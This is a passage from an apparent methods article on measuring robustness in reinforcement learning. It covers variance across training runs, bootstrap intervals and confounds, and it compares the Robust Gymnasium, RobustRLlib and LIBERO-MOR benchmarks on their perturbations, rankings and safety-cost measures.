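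The upper reference in *RobustRLlib*, scored as 100, also represents different levels of performance on different tasks. It is expert performance on Hopper, the usual threshold for solving CarRacing, and only the level of an ordinary PPO policy on Pusher, where an arm pushes an object to a target.

### Episodes and training runs

Two sources of chance affect a measured return. The same policy gets different returns in different episodes, for example because the robot starts in a slightly different position. Training the same algorithm again, with different random starting weights and different experience, also produces a different policy. If an experimenter trains $n$ policies and tests each in $m$ episodes, the standard error of the average return is

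$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{nm}} ,$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the standard deviation between episodes of one policy.

Suppose $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 600 and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ is 500. With one policy and 50 episodes, the standard error calculated from the episodes alone is 71, but the standard error for the training method is 604. Running 1,000 episodes reduces the first figure to 16 and the second only to 600. Training ten policies and testing each in 50 episodes reduces the standard error for the method to 191.

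Error bars over one agent's episodes support claims only about that agent, such as "this policy loses return under this attack". They don't show that its training method is more robust, because another run of the same method might produce a much better or worse policy.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported the median of 11 DDPG agents and trained at least 15 agents for each PPO setting. Reporting the median prevents an experimenter from presenting one lucky run as typical, but it doesn't show how much the runs varied. They chose the median DDPG agent by its return under the strongest attack, so its clean return may not be typical of the method.

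More training runs give a more precise estimate of a method's true median return. Each run's return is equally likely to fall above or below that median, so the number of runs below it is distributed like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With 11 runs, the interval from the third-lowest to the third-highest return contains the true median with 93% confidence. With five, 94% confidence requires the full range from lowest to highest. With three, even the full range gives only 75%.

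Comparisons between methods have the same limitation. If two methods are equally robust and an experimenter trains three agents with each, there is a 10% chance that all three agents from one method will beat all three from the other. This is because there are 20 equally likely ways to divide six ranked agents into two groups of three, and in two of them one method takes the top three places. With five agents each, the chance is less than 1%.

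Testing the same agents under many perturbations adds information about those agents but doesn't add training runs. *RobustRLlib* accounts for this by resampling training runs to compute its main intervals. It trains each method five times and averages 20 episodes per run under each condition. It then draws five runs with replacement, recalculates the result and repeats this 10,000 times. Each draw uses the same runs for every condition of a task, because a run that does unusually well under one perturbation may also do well under others. The procedure doesn't resample tasks, so the intervals don't show whether a result would hold on new tasks.

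The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. *RobustRLlib* includes three methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings and use generative models to predict future states. On average, they score 9.8 points more than the library's six standard algorithms. Most of this apparent gain comes from the choice of base algorithm. All three methods build on IQL, one of the stronger standard algorithms, and they beat IQL itself by only 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9.

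Differences in training time can also distort a comparison. The library trains ATLA for about 5 million steps, following ATLA's original settings, and ordinary PPO for 2 million. Some of ATLA's advantage over PPO may come from the extra training.

### What three benchmarks fix and leave open

A benchmark can keep some of these choices the same across papers. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a common interface for more than 60 task environments, while the other two benchmarks specify complete sets of tests.

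| Benchmark | Fixed | Left open | Training runs | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues | Tasks and kinds of disturbance | Choice of task, disturbance, strength and timing | 3, or 5 with several agents | Return, and cost in safety tasks |
| *RobustRLlib* | 273 perturbation configurations, reference returns | New methods, tasks and disturbances | 5, or 3 for simulated humanoid and drawer tasks | Normalised score; survival, cost and tracking on some robot tasks |
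| LIBERO-MOR, by Chen and colleagues | 40 tasks, 22 perturbations, 3 severities, starting seeds | Model and the software connecting it to the simulator | 1 published model each | Success |

Two papers can both use Robust Gymnasium and still run very different tests. Gu and colleagues' examples include normally distributed noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15, and uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8. The uniform noise is always positive, so it also shifts every reading upwards, by 0.5 on average. Users can apply a disturbance during testing alone or during both training and testing. If it was also applied during training, a low return may mean that the policy learned poorly, not that it is sensitive to perturbations. A paper that uses this benchmark therefore needs to report all these settings.

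*RobustRLlib* fixes much more, but the 220 configurations in its main ranking change physical properties such as gravity, friction and motor strength, or interfere with the chosen action, and none perturbs what the policy observes. Across these tests, robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the strongest, a narrowing that a single average would hide.

The observation tests belong to a separate set of 44 configurations, all on Hopper: 22 settings, each used for both online and offline methods. Five of these settings perturb observations. Three add random noise, in one case scaled to each entry's spread, and two use MAD with budgets of 0.02 and 0.05. ATLA-SA (called ATLA-PPO earlier) did best on these five. It trained on Hopper with a budget of 0.075, so if all three budgets use the same units, the tests stop before the budget at which its performance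 is most likely to fall. MAD is also far from the strongest attack on Hopper. The result supports a claim about small perturbations on one task, but not about observation robustness in general.

LIBERO-MOR perturbs images, instructions, position readings, actions and the physical scene. Across its seven models, success rates ranged from 79% to 97% in clean episodes and from 40% to 63% under perturbation. Perturbation changed only the middle three places in the ranking. AVA-VLA and GR00T-N1.7 both succeeded in 95% of clean episodes, but GR00T-N1.7 was 7.7 points ahead under perturbation. CogACT rose from fifth place to third, although it had only two fewer clean successes than each of those models.

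The overall average gives each of the 22 perturbations equal weight. Ten affect vision and only two affect the physical scene, so vision counts five times as much. The ranking can change if a user cares about only one kind of perturbation. π0.5 has the highest overall success rate, at 62.7%, but comes fourth on vision, where it scores 56.2% and TBD-VLA leads with 60.9%. The gap between the two models can also depend on the strength of the perturbation. They are almost equal under mild motion blur, at 65.5% and 65.0%, but under strong motion blur TBD-VLA still succeeds in 64.5% of episodes and π0.5 in only 0.5%.

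The size of the losses in LIBERO-MOR needs a further check. π0.5 succeeded in 97% of clean episodes, but for 18 of the 22 perturbations its success at the mildest severity was between 68.5% and 76%. With JPEG compression at quality 90, which a person would hardly notice, it succeeded 74.5% of the time. With five extra objects in the scene, the strongest setting for that perturbation, it succeeded 93% of the time. It would be surprising if so many different mild disturbances each caused a drop of 20 to 30 points, so some other difference between the clean and perturbed episodes may be responsible for part of it. Running the perturbation software with its strength set to zero would test this. If success still fell, the retention ratios would understate the robustness of all the models.

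LIBERO-MOR also compares published models, not training methods. Its five seeds per task set the starting conditions of episodes, and nobody retrained the models for the test. It can show that one published model is more robust than another, but the cause could be the architecture, the training data, a lucky training run or the software that connects the model to the simulator.

### Measures of behaviour in the benchmarks

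None of the three benchmarks reports an action-flip rate or the distance between the actions a policy takes on clean and perturbed observations. LIBERO-MOR records only success or failure. Chen and colleagues suggest adding recovery time, partial progress and the quality of the robot's movements. Gu and colleagues report return and, in safety tasks, a cost for behaviour such as moving too fast.

*RobustRLlib* reports task-specific measures of performance, but only on its more advanced robot tasks. For a simulated humanoid, it records how often the robot stays upright for 20 seconds when its actions are delayed. For a vision-language-action model that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, it measures how closely the robot's joints follow a recorded demonstration. For an arm that opens a drawer, it records both success and a penalty for approaching or exceeding its joint limits.

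Policies with the same success rate can differ in safety, as the drawer task shows. DR-PPO trains with randomly varied physical properties, and SPiDR-PPO adds a penalty when the safety of an outcome is uncertain. Under changed friction, mass and delays, both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but SPiDR-PPO stayed within the cost limit in 84% of episodes and DR-PPO in none. These tests changed the physical conditions, not the observations, but success and cost could be measured the same way under an observation attack. Recording the policy's actions on clean and perturbed observations at each step would also give the flip rate or action distance.
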